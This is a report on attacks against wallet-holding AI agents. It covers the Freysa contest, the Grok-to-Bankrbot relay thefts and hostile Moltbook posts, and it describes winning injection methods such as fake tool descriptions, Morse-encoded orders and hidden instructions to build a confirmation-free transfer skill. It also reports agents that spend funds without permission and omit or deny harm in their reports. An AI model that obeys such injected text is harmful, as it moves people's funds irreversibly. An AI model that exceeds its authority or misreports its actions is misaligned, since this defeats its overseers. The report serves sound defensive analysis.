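# Manipulation of AI agents by other AI agents and by malicious prompts in blockchain systems

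## AI agents that hold wallets, and why text can move their money

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. A wallet agent is an AI agent with a tool that can make a blockchain wallet sign and send transactions. Anyone who can influence what its model reads has some chance of influencing where its money goes. The text used in an attack may come from a stranger on a social network. The attack is an agent-to-agent attack if another AI agent writes the text or passes on text that someone else wrote.

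Companies already sell wallets for AI agents. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced its Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* quotes the company's explanation that agents without their own money are "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point." Coinbase also launched the blockchain Base, whose *Wallet setup* guide explains how developers can give an agent a wallet. Coinbase's wallet comes with ready-made skills for sending a dollar-backed currency, trading and paying. Bankr, a competing service, gives every agent a wallet that works on five blockchains. These products remove the approval step, where a person might have noticed an odd recipient.

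### What a signature authorises

A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and payments that many computers maintain together. Ethereum is a useful example because many other blockchains, including Base, follow its design. An Ethereum account has an address, a balance and a pair of linked numbers, the private key and the public key. The private key is 64 hexadecimal characters long. Software computes the public key from the private key, and the address from the public key, but nobody can reverse these calculations. A wallet is an application for using the account, and it contains no coins. As the ethereum.org documentation page *Ethereum accounts* puts it, "you hold private keys" while the funds stay on the ledger.

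A transaction is an instruction from an account. It specifies a recipient, an amount and a maximum fee, and includes a counter so that nobody can submit the same payment twice. Signing means combining this instruction with the account's private key to produce a cryptographic signature, which any computer on the network can check without learning the key. Suppose Eve broadcasts a request to move five ether (Ethereum's own currency) from Alice's account to hers. Eve can't sign it without Alice's private key, so the network can tell that the request didn't come from Alice and rejects it.

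Most other assets on Ethereum are tokens. A token is an entry in a table of balances maintained by a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. To send tokens, an account sends the contract a transaction whose data field specifies the transfer function, the recipient and the amount. That field is a string of raw bytes, and *Transactions*, also on ethereum.org, warns that it can be extremely hard to verify what such a transaction will do before signing it. The site calls this "blind signing". Newer wallets first translate the bytes into plain language, which helps a human signer and would also help an agent if its tools include the translation.

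After signing the transaction, the wallet broadcasts it, and a validator, one of the computers that assemble the ledger, puts it into a block. The network later marks the block as final, and after that only an attack costing many billions of dollars could change it. No bank can recall the payment. The US Federal Trade Commission notes in *What To Know About Cryptocurrency* that credit card companies have a process for disputing purchases, whereas a cryptocurrency payment usually comes back only if the recipient returns it.

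Algithami (2026) argues in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, that these properties make a wallet unlike the other tools that developers connect to agents. He contrasts it with a weather service, where a bad query returns wrong information and the access key has a limited scope. He calls signing power a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has it controls the money. The weather example slightly overstates the contrast, since plenty of ordinary web services also move money, but the comparison with a card payment is fair, and the lack of a dispute process for wallet transfers is a real difference.

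Only some blockchain agents can lose money on their own. Algithami's survey separates agents that only read data, or simulate and propose transactions, from those that execute under delegated authority, sign autonomously or work in groups. If someone misleads an agent that only reads data, its owner gets bad advice but can still ignore it. Once an agent can execute transactions under delegated authority, misleading it can cause a loss without any further decision by a person.

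### From reading to paying

When a user tells a wallet agent to pay a designer's invoice, for example, the agent's software fetches the invoice, adds its standing instructions and some records of earlier payments, and gives all of this to the model as text along with the request. The model replies with the name of the transfer tool, an address and an amount. Ordinary code passes these to the wallet, which signs and broadcasts the transaction. The software then stores a record of what happened, which the model may read the next time.

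Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, turned this loop into a small formal model. The context, which is everything the model reads before it acts, has four components at each step t:

cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

Here p stands for the user's prompts, d for outside data such as web pages, price feeds or replies on a social network, h for the history of past interactions, and k for fixed knowledge, the only term without a time index because it doesn't change between steps. The model M gives each possible sequence of actions a probability that depends on the context, P(a | c) = M(c), and the agent takes the most probable sequence. The action then changes what the agent reads next, cₜ₊₁ = F(cₜ, aₜ). In the invoice example, F adds the finished payment to h.

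Describing an agent as picking the most probable action is a simplification, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Algithami notes that their outputs vary from run to run even on identical input. So a malicious message that fails once may work on the next attempt, and an attacker who can write to the agent for free can keep trying.

The formula separates the four components, but the model receives them as one body of text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the data could not run as a command. A language model has no separate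 input for data. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, including both instructions and data.

David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders can persuade it to use privileges they lack on their behalf. Developers can make this happen less often, but he argues that they should still plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For a wallet agent, that means planning for an attacker who can send funds from the wallet.

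### Direct, indirect and memory injection

Prompt injection is text written so that a model treats it as an instruction. Patlan and colleagues write the attacker's text as δ, a limited addition to the context. The attack succeeds if the altered context, c′, makes the agent likely to take an action that the original context did not justify. They name each type of attack after the component to which the attacker adds δ.

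In direct prompt injection the attacker writes to the agent as a user would:

c′ = (p ⊕ δ, d, k, h)

In indirect prompt injection the attacker plants the text in something that the agent will fetch:

c′ = (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h)

The designer's invoice could contain a line, invisible to a human reader, that gives the model a different account to pay. The user's request would still be sensible, and the attacker would not have to contact the agent directly.

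Memory injection puts false records into the agent's stored history:

c′ = (p, d, k, h ⊕ δ)

Patlan and colleagues describe two ways to plant malicious instructions in an agent's memory. An attacker may gain write access to the database that stores the memory, through careless permissions, a break-in or an insider. Or the attacker may use an ordinary prompt injection in one conversation and rely on the agent to save it, so that it affects later conversations. This second way needs no access to the database, and the person who loses money may never have seen the malicious message, as the researchers showed in experiments on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building crypto agents.

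The paper's scheme has no named attack on the remaining component, k, the agent's fixed knowledge. This knowledge is harder to reach because it normally changes only when a developer edits it. Attackers can still reach it, though. The paper cites a demonstration in which they altered agents' character files, which serve as standing instructions, to make the agents promote fraudulent tokens.

The distinction between p and d is less firm than the notation suggests, which matters a good deal when agents talk to one another. Whether a message from another agent belongs to p or to d depends on whom the receiving agent obeys. Some agents take orders from anyone who addresses them, so every stranger is a user. Others should treat strangers' messages only as d, and a developer may well have told them to, but that instruction is itself text in the same context as the messages it applies to.

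### Why the key can stay secret

Developers of wallet agents generally don't show private keys to the language model. ElizaOS keeps keys in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the software that the model cannot read. Coinbase, according to Base, keeps them in its own infrastructure. This protects the keys from one attack, in which someone persuades the model to print everything in its context.

An attacker who can write to a wallet agent doesn't need its private key if he can deceive the model into calling the payment tool. Patlan and colleagues observe that a sandbox does nothing to stop this deception. Once the model calls the tool, the wallet signs with the genuine key, and the network accepts the transaction because it checks only the signature. *Transactions* describes a signature as proof that a transaction came from the sender "and was not sent fraudulently". This is right about forgery,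 but a transaction from a deceived agent can be fraudulent even though it really does come from the sender's account.

Better protection of keys therefore doesn't help much here. Algithami describes custody schemes that split signing power among several parties, so that a thief who steals one share gets nothing. These schemes help against theft, but if every party signs whatever the agent submits, a misled agent will still collect all the signatures it needs.

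### Freysa, November 2024

An early public demonstration was a game built around Freysa, an agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency. On 22 November 2024, its developers let anyone pay to send it messages. They had instructed it never to release the money and told it that nothing could change this rule. Whoever got it to pay out anyway would keep the pot.

The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the last, up to a cap of $4,500, with 70% of the fees going into the prize. Some players posed as security auditors, and others appealed to trust between humans and machines. After 482 attempts by 195 players, one called p0pular.eth won $47,316.05. By then a single message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*.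 Simon Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* gives slightly lower figures of $444.36 for the last message and about $45,000 for the prize. The difference may be due only to the changing dollar price of ether, which the players paid in.

The winner misdescribed one of Freysa's tools instead of contesting the rule. Freysa had one function for approving a payout and another for refusing it. The winning message imitated configuration text from an operator. It described the approval function as the one for accepting incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. Under that description, approving was consistent with guarding the pot, so the model called the function, which worked as written and emptied the pot. In the notation above, this is direct injection, an addition to p.

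Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, is sceptical of such contests when the organisers hide the agent's instructions. He takes this one more seriously because the instructions and source code were public. Players could study the tool's definition before paying, which an attacker on a closed system could not do.

OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, classifies the case as harm to property. That seems a stretch, since the developers had offered the money to whoever could extract it and the players' own fees had filled most of the pot. Researchers measure attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Freysa's was 1 in 482, or about 0.2%, though this is only a rough figure because the attempts were not repeated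 trials of one message. A single failure was enough to lose the whole pool, with no way to reverse the transfer, even though a 0.2% failure rate would look excellent in most software tests. The winning message cost less than $450 and won over a hundred times as much.

The models that have replaced those of 2024, the year of Freysa, are still vulnerable. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies and lifted spending caps.

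### How agents reach one another, and who is behind an attack

Freysa's opponents were people who typed messages to it. An agent can also encounter hostile text in anything another agent writes, and this text can reach it through several channels.

| Channel | What the receiving agent reads | Where it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Replies and mentions on a social network | d, or p if the agent takes orders from replies |
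| Direct messages | Requests and answers from another agent | p or d, depending on whom the agent obeys |
| Registries | Descriptions of agents and services in a directory, usually supplied by those who run them | d |
| Shared memory | Records that another agent wrote to a common store | h |
| Payment requests | A price, a recipient and often a description of what is for sale | d |

Shared memory is perhaps the least obvious of these, because no message seems to pass between agents. Patlan and colleagues point out that when agents share a memory store, a compromised agent can overwrite what another remembers. Payment requests are the channel most directly tied to money. Coinbase's agent wallet has built-in support for x402, a protocol in which a web service answers a request with a bill that the agent can pay without a person's involvement.

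Who is behind a malicious message affects which defenses work. Often a person uses somebody else's agent as a relay. The relaying agent has no hostile purpose and its operator may not know about the attack, as when Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted text that the trading agent Bankrbot treated as an order. Checking the sender's identity does little to stop an attack through a relay, because the sender is who it claims to be.

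A person can also run a hostile agent, for example to list a fake service or bargain in bad faith. Identity and reputation matter more in this case because there is an account to block and an operator to look for. But the operator can open new accounts, and an agent lets one person approach far more victims than they could write to by hand.

Agents can also do harm without anyone directing them to. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, reported that an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and left the spending out of its report. The case is weak evidence about agents attacking one another, because the money was only for testing and the agent overstepped its own authority rather than manipulating another agent. It does show that an agent can misuse a wallet without an attacker, and a filter that searches incoming text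 for a stranger's instructions would not detect this.

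## One agent's reply becomes another agent's command: the Grok and Bankrbot thefts

Bankrbot is Bankr's agent on the social network X. A user tags it in a public post and says in ordinary English what to buy, sell or send, and Bankrbot carries out the order using that user's wallet. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, including the account that xAI's chatbot, Grok, uses to answer people who tag it. On 4 May 2026 someone took 3 billion tokens from Grok's wallet by getting Grok to write a reply. The thief didn't need a password, a private key or a flaw in any smart contract.

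### The first loss, March 2025

Grok's wallet dates from March 2025, when an X user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot issued the token through Clanker, an automated service for launching tokens on Base. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), when an account first deals with Bankrbot, the bot uses Privy, a service that links X logins to cryptocurrency wallets, to create a wallet for the account. Clanker pays part of a token's trading fees to its creator, and Bankr treated Grok as the creator of DRB.

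*The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that DRB reached a market value of $38 million within three days. Other users got Grok to launch 16 more tokens, and by 13 March the wallet had collected over half a million dollars in fees.

At the time, Bankr let an account issue tokens only if it held 5 million of Bankr's own tokens, and Grok's wallet didn't have enough. According to The Block, a member of Bankr's community sent the missing tokens, and the token launch went ahead. Neither Grok nor xAI had to accept the transfer, so an outsider could unlock a function in somebody else's wallet by sending it tokens. The 2026 attack reportedly exploited a similar arrangement.

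The first loss came on 7 March, the day DRB launched. Peaster reports that a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ether of the fees. Bankr responded by making its bot ignore Grok. Bankr's anonymous founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, told The Block that "Grok was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet and safeguard its funds."

OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) classifies this episode as background information rather than an incident because the monitor found no evidence of harm. The entry draws on The Block's article, which doesn't mention the loss of 4 ether. Anyone counting incidents from that database would therefore miss this loss, which came fourteen months before the larger theft.

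### The theft of 4 May 2026, step by step

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest reconstruction of the attack. It relies on the blockchain record for the transfer of 3 billion DRB out of Grok's wallet, and mostly on X posts from around that time for the events before it. The post that started the attack has disappeared.

The theft depended first on how Bankr decides who owns a wallet. In a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the company explained that it doesn't hold the keys and that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet." This rule is reasonable for a person's account, because a stranger would have to break in to post from it, but Grok writes posts at the request of strangers. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, concludes that anyone who could influence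 Grok's activity on X effectively controlled its wallet. She works for Giskard, which sells security testing for AI systems, but her conclusion follows from Bankr's own description. Bankr had no separate way to ask the wallet's owner to confirm a payment, and xAI had no administrator access that its staff could have used to stop one.

The next step involved a Bankr Club membership, which came as an NFT, a unique token that can serve as a ticket. John reports in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* that the membership let Grok's wallet sign and send transfers without manual approval. Rivera Campos reports that it lifted transfer limits. CryptoSlate more cautiously writes that the NFT reportedly widened the wallet's privileges, and does not treat it as the whole explanation.

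The reports disagree about how the NFT got into the wallet. CryptoSlate says the attacker found it there before the attack, and The Insider, which relies on CryptoSlate, repeats this. John, Rivera Campos, BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* all say the attacker sent it. Their agreement is weak evidence, since John takes the claim from a single X user and the others may have done the same. The public ledger should record who sent the NFT and when. John gives a transaction number for the DRB payment but not for the NFT.

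Bankr's mistake is much the same in either version. If the membership did widen the wallet's powers, Bankr treated holding a token as permission to spend more freely, even though anyone can send a token to any address. Bankr could have required the account's owner to approve the new powers before they took effect. It now describes the original Club NFTs as collectibles that do not grant membership, and customers subscribe through chat instead.

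The attacker then posted a message on X for Grok to decode. Most accounts describe it as Morse code, and CryptoSlate mentions reports of further formatting tricks. John writes that nobody captured the message before it vanished, and she lists Morse code only as a technique known from similar attacks. The message was probably in Morse code, since so many people described it that way. But without the wording, nobody can tell whether Grok simply translated a puzzle or whether the post contained something more manipulative.

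Grok's public reply reportedly gave the decoded text in plain English, including the tag @bankrbot and an order to send the tokens. Writing the order in Morse code would have helped the attacker get past any filter that searched incoming posts for payment instructions in plain words. A check on the decoded text before Grok published it could have caught the order, but xAI would have needed to know that a sentence tagging this bot could move money.

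Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the owner of Grok's wallet and broadcast the transfer. It relied on the account name, which correctly identified Grok as the sender, but didn't check whether the order had originated with a stranger. No limit on the amount or list of permitted recipients stopped the payment, and no person had to confirm it. John reports that the attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost at once, and that the attacker's X account went offline within minutes.

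Estimates of the loss run from about $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto gives a figure near $174,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives two ranges, $150,000 to $200,000 and $155,000 to $180,000. All of these estimates are for the same 3 billion tokens, so they differ only in the price used. They are market values, and a sale this large may have fetched less. Rivera Campos notes that the sale briefly disturbed the price of DRB.

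### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of fault a confused deputy, a term David C applies to language models in general. Bankrbot was the deputy in this theft. The attacker could not move money out of Grok's wallet himself, so he got Bankrbot, which could, to do it for him.

Grok only relayed the command. As far as the published accounts show, it had no payment tool in this exchange and could only write a post. The attacker needed the command to appear under Grok's name so that Bankrbot would spend Grok's money. If he had posted the same English sentence from his own account, Bankrbot would have looked for the money in the attacker's wallet.

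Suppose a company's receptionist types whatever callers dictate and sends it out on company letterhead, and the company's bank pays any order written on that letterhead. A caller can empty the company's account by dictating a payment order, even though the receptionist has no access to the account. Better forgery detection at the bank would not prevent this, because the letterhead is genuine.

Similarly, Bankr's design used the name of the posting account to determine both who sent a message and whether the owner of the money wanted the payment. This nearly always works for human users, because people don't usually post payment orders that strangers have dictated to them. But a chatbot's replies are largely made from what other people ask for, so a payment order posted from its account may not reflect what the owner wants.

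In the previous section's notation, the attacker's post reached Grok as p, a user's request, and decoding Morse code is a normal thing to ask of a chatbot. Bankrbot then treated Grok's reply as p too, an order from its own customer, when it should have treated it as d, outside data that might contain anything. Accounts of the theft call it prompt injection, and Bankr described "a prompt-injection exploit" against Grok. The term fits Bankrbot better because, if the common account of the post is right, Grok did what the user asked and had no rule against it.

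Bankr was better placed than xAI to block these attacks, because it knew exactly which sentences its bot would accept as payment orders and could refuse to act on them. xAI can't be expected to know this about every other company's bot. CryptoSlate suggests checking decoded messages before Grok publishes them and removing text that looks like a command to another program. This might stop some attacks, but an attacker who fails with Morse code can ask for a translation from another language, or for a poem that contains the order. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always reword the message.

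David C also passes on a design rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If Bankrbot had applied this rule to the stranger's text, it could not have spent Grok's money, because the stranger was not entitled to spend it.

The rule is harder to apply when text passes through a relay. Bankrbot received a post from Grok, and nothing in it showed which words had come from the attacker. An agent could try to trace the source of each phrase, but that source is easily lost when a model rewrites someone else's text. A cruder solution is to treat everything from a public chatbot as if a stranger had written it. The chatbot then can't give orders even when its own operator wants it to, but this seems a minor drawback for an account like Grok's. Bankr once used a version of this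 solution.

### The safeguard that a rewrite removed

After the theft, 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a hard-coded block on replies from Grok. CryptoSlate reports that the block was meant to stop one language model from injecting instructions into another. When Bankr rewrote the agent, the new version didn't include the block. The block is probably the measure that Bankr announced in March 2025, although the founder's stated reason at the time was that Grok couldn't look after money.

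Bankr therefore knew of the danger, had lost some of Grok's funds to it, and had a fix that would have stopped this attack. The 2026 theft was partly a failure of ordinary software maintenance. An automated test that sent Bankrbot a payment order from Grok's account and checked that it refused would have shown the developers that the block was missing.

0xDeployer has said that Bankr has installed a stronger block on Grok's account. This closes the route the attacker used, but an X account's posts can still command its Bankr wallet in general. Another chatbot with an X account and a Bankr wallet could therefore create the same problem unless Bankr blocks it too.

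Bankr also pointed customers to three optional controls. Two limit API keys, the credentials that outside programs use to connect to Bankr, and would not have stopped an attack through a public reply. The third stops an account's wallet from acting on replies on X. It would have prevented the theft if someone had turned it on, but Bankr had created Grok's wallet automatically, and nobody seems to have been managing it.

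Default limits are more useful for such a wallet because nobody has to choose them. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists a default limit of $500 per transaction, well under 1% of the sum taken. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which uses the theft as one of its cases, points out that a check on the recipient and amount works no matter how the attacker persuaded the agent.

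### Getting the money back

0xDeployer reported that 80% of the funds had come back and that the DRB community would discuss what to do about the rest. According to CryptoSlate, the remainder was reportedly an informal bug bounty, the kind of reward companies pay people for reporting security flaws.

The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected this description and called the case outright theft. According to BeInCrypto, the group said the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. Rivera Campos also writes that the money came back after people had identified the attacker. He had sold the tokens at once and closed his X account, which fits the Task Force's version better than Bankr's, since someone who wanted to report a flaw would have had reason to stay in contact.

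The partial recovery is weak evidence that such thefts can be reversed. No blockchain mechanism, bank or court undid the payment. If the attacker had hidden his identity more carefully, the wallet would probably have lost everything he took.

### Would a current model do the same?

Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University tried to repeat the relay in a laboratory. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), they describe a system that rebuilds reported incidents offline, with synthetic data and no real wallets. For each incident, they also build a control that lacks only the suspected cause. For a prompt injection attack, the control replaces the malicious text with neutral text of the same length. Ordinary code then checks the outcome, for example the ledger, to see whether any harm occurred.

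Wang and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and none of the five repeated the Grok transfer. They then tried older or weaker models, and one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the transfer in the unchanged test. They conclude that the report describes a mistake that current models no longer make. If they are right, the theft was partly a semantic attack, one whose success depends on which model reads the message.

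This is only slightly reassuring. For incidents that none of the five models repeated, there were few enough trials that the true failure rate could still be as high as 11% to 20%. A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can post as often as he likes. Two of the five models also remain fairly easy to mislead. Across all the tests involving untrusted instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 22% of sessions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused none. Bankr's help page lists Gemini 3 Flash, a predecessor of Gemini 3.5 Flash, as its basic model, though it isn't clear which model was running on 4 May.

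The outcome must also depend on how the test presents Grok's reply. A model may well refuse a payment order inside somebody else's post. Bankrbot, however, treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner, and an agent that refused owners' orders would be useless to its customers. A more capable model can't correct this if the surrounding software has already marked the order as genuine, so to that extent the fault lay in the system's design.

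The theft is also unusual among recorded agent failures. Wang and colleagues collected 72 incidents in which an agent caused harm in actual use and the cause met their conditions for replication. Of these, 62 involved no attacker, and only 2 involved prompt injection. Their catalogue covers agents of every kind, most of which don't hold money that could be stolen, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are on agents that control wallets.

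### Fourteen more wallets

On 19 May 2026, about two weeks after the theft from Grok, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. Some coverage dates the breach to 20 May. The company halted swaps, transfers and token launches, and promised to reimburse the victims. There is little evidence that this breach was a repeat of the Grok theft, though many reports present it as one.

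Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, brought the explanation to wide attention. He posted a description of "a social engineering exploit targeting the trust layer between automated agents", in particular an interaction between Grok and Bankrbot. AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) presents this description as his own finding, but his original post, which The Merkle (2026) reproduces, says in Chinese that it came from @bankrbot's reply. Yu Xian added only that the attack seemed to target the two bots together, and he pointed to an earlier, similar theft from Grok's wallet.

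The trading agent, which answers customers from that account, apparently generated the reply automatically. Bankr's staff publish company announcements from the same account, so readers can easily mistake the agent's guess for a company statement. A language model asked about a new theft could easily have produced an explanation that fitted the famous theft from two weeks before. Agents' reports of their own actions are also unreliable. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them.

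There are good reasons to doubt the explanation. In the theft of 4 May, a reply from Grok's account moved money out of Grok's wallet because Bankr linked the two. The same trick would not give access to wallets belonging to 14 other customers unless Bankr had another flaw. Bankr had also said after the first theft that it was blocking Grok more strictly.

One of the victims, the technology entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost the ether in a wallet connected to an AI assistant project, but his other tokens remained. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that he saw no sign of anyone else logging in to his Bankr account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) reports that Bankr told victims to create fresh seed phrases (lists of words from which a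 wallet computes its keys) on clean devices and to search their computers for malware. That advice also fits a key theft, since it would be largely pointless after a deceptive message to Bankrbot, but Bankr might have given it as a precaution if it didn't yet know the cause.

The size of the loss is uncertain as well. The Merkle estimates at least $170,000. AMBCrypto gives a total of $150,000, but Bitcoinist reports that some users claimed to have lost that much from a single wallet, which would mean the other 13 wallets lost nothing. Bitcoinist also mentions $440,000, the amount Yu Xian found in three addresses linked to the attacker. Those addresses may have held money from elsewhere, so this figure is not an estimate of what Bankr's customers lost.

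Bankr promised further updates on the breach, but none of this coverage reports any finding by the company about the cause. The theft of 4 May is a well-supported case of one agent treating another's reply as a command, because the payment is on the public ledger and Bankr's founder has explained what happened. For the 14 wallets, the main evidence of such an attack is a reply from the agent that was allegedly deceived.

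## Instructions planted for other agents to read and pass on

The attacker who emptied Grok's wallet wrote instructions for two particular bots. Other attackers put instructions in a post or web page and wait for agents to read them. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, works well against agents that collect new text on a schedule, since nobody has to send them a link.

Most of researchers' material on such attacks comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and thousands of topic boards. Its members are mainly agents running on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent working around the clock on its owner's computer. OpenClaw gives the agent access to files, messaging accounts and any other tools the owner connects, which can include a wallet.

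### How a post reaches an agent

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The owner installs Moltbook as a skill, a text file of instructions for a new task. The agent follows the file's instruction to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a checklist that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. From then on, the agent regularly downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and follows the steps in it. It reads recent posts and sometimes comments or writes a post of its own. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, notes that no person reviews the new content before the agent processes it.

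The agent's context then contains a stranger's post alongside the owner's instructions. The attacker may ask for a transfer openly or put the request in markup that isn't visible on the page.

The attack succeeds only if the agent opens the post, the model follows the instructions in it, the wallet contains money, and no spending limit or confirmation step blocks the transaction. Counting hostile posts helps estimate how often agents encounter them, but not how often the other conditions are met.

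The checklist file on Moltbook's server influences agents far more than a stranger's post does. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the file and added an instruction not to post just because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616, though they had only four days of data after the change. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect while it was in a separate reference document. An attacker who could edit the checklist might therefore steer a large share of Moltbook's agents at once, whereas one who could only post would have to compete with the checklist's instructions.

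### What researchers counted on Moltbook

The table below compares three counts of hostile material on the forum. The earliest is in *Risk Assessment Report*, by Riegler and Gautam (2026) of the Norwegian research institute Simula. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) covers more than ten times as many posts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues cover the longest period.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
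|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, 28–31 January | Apparently a search for text patterns | 506 posts (2.6%) with instructions aimed at agents |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January–13 February | A language model sorted the posts, and an expert reviewed those it marked malicious | 3,378 malicious posts (1.48%) |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments, 27 January–9 March | Software compared each item with examples that people had labelled | 179,136 malicious items (7.2%) |

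These percentages measure different things, and only the Simula figure is a count of prompt injection. 10a Labs' malicious class also includes ordinary scams, malware and leaks of private data, and its second-largest group is predictions that civilisation will collapse. Zerhoudi and colleagues include comments, and they label an item malicious when its wording most resembles that of malicious examples, which is weaker evidence than an expert's reading. They label 48% of the items on economic topics malicious. That may be too high for a forum full of amateur trading talk, but it suggests that money attracts much of the abuse.

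Riegler and Gautam's 506 posts are often less alarming than the phrase "prompt injection" suggests. Their main example is a request for agents to upvote the post and follow an account. A pattern search may also pick up a post that quotes an attack to warn others. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* covers 137,014 items from Moltbook, and 65.2% of the injections it counts try to replace the agent's identity with a new persona. An agent that accepts the persona may be easier to rob later, but these posts are not themselves requests for money.

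Simula researchers also warn of a "dormant botnet", because 1.5 million agents had registered and fewer than 1% had posted in their sample. This seems exaggerated, since an account that never visits the forum can't read an attack there. Zerhoudi and colleagues found posts from 120,811 accounts over 40 days, which is still a large audience but less than a tenth of the number registered.

### Posts that tried to obtain cryptocurrency

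Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes the clearest attempt to take funds. One account posted a story in which an agent claimed that its owner abused it and that it had decided to publish his Ethereum key in revenge. The story seems to have been bait. Agents that looked at the account's other threads found posts with added instructions under a tag marking them as critical.

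In these instructions, the attacker told the agent reading the post to create a new skill for transferring cryptocurrency, with the confirmation step turned off. The attacker was therefore trying to change what the agent could do, as well as asking it to pay. An agent that saved the skill might have kept it after finishing with the post. The next section covers the separate problem of how planted text survives in an agent's stored history.

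Some agents replied with warnings. One posted a detailed analysis of the attack, and another told readers not to process the text. Zenity Labs treats this as an early form of threat detection by agents. The warnings are encouraging, but they come too late for an agent that has already acted on the post, and an attacker could just as easily post false ones.

Permiso, an identity security company, found a wider range of attacks. According to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*, some agents told others to delete their own accounts, claimed authority they didn't have, or spread text meant to disable a model's safety rules. Others ran financial schemes, including attempts to inflate token prices. SecurityWeek doesn't say how many attacks of each kind Permiso found.

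None of this work documents a completed theft. Zenity Labs write that nobody has verified whether the attempts succeeded, and 10a Labs did not try to measure what happened to agents that read the posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues came closer to a test by looking up the cryptocurrency addresses that appeared on Moltbook. Of 12,470 different Ethereum addresses, 3,529 had past transactions. In a preliminary random sample, however, they saw little connection between the transactions and the posts, and several payments came well before the post that mentioned the address.

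A public ledger should make such thefts easier to find than most fraud. If a post names an address, anyone can look for payments sent there after the post appeared. But the ledger doesn't record why somebody paid, so an investigator would also need the sending agent's logs or an owner who noticed the loss. Some small thefts could have gone unreported. The evidence so far supports the claim that people and agents tried to steal cryptocurrency on Moltbook, but it doesn't establish whether anyone succeeded.

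### A few operators behind many accounts

Two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, produced 7,179 posts on 31 January alone, and 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both. Most of the posts repeated a slogan about trading votes. The other 1,884 contained a prompt injection that combined hidden text imitating system instructions with fake commands to upvote and follow. At the peak, 4,999 posts appeared in one minute. An agent reading the forum and composing replies doesn't post like this, so the operator almost certainly used a simple script.

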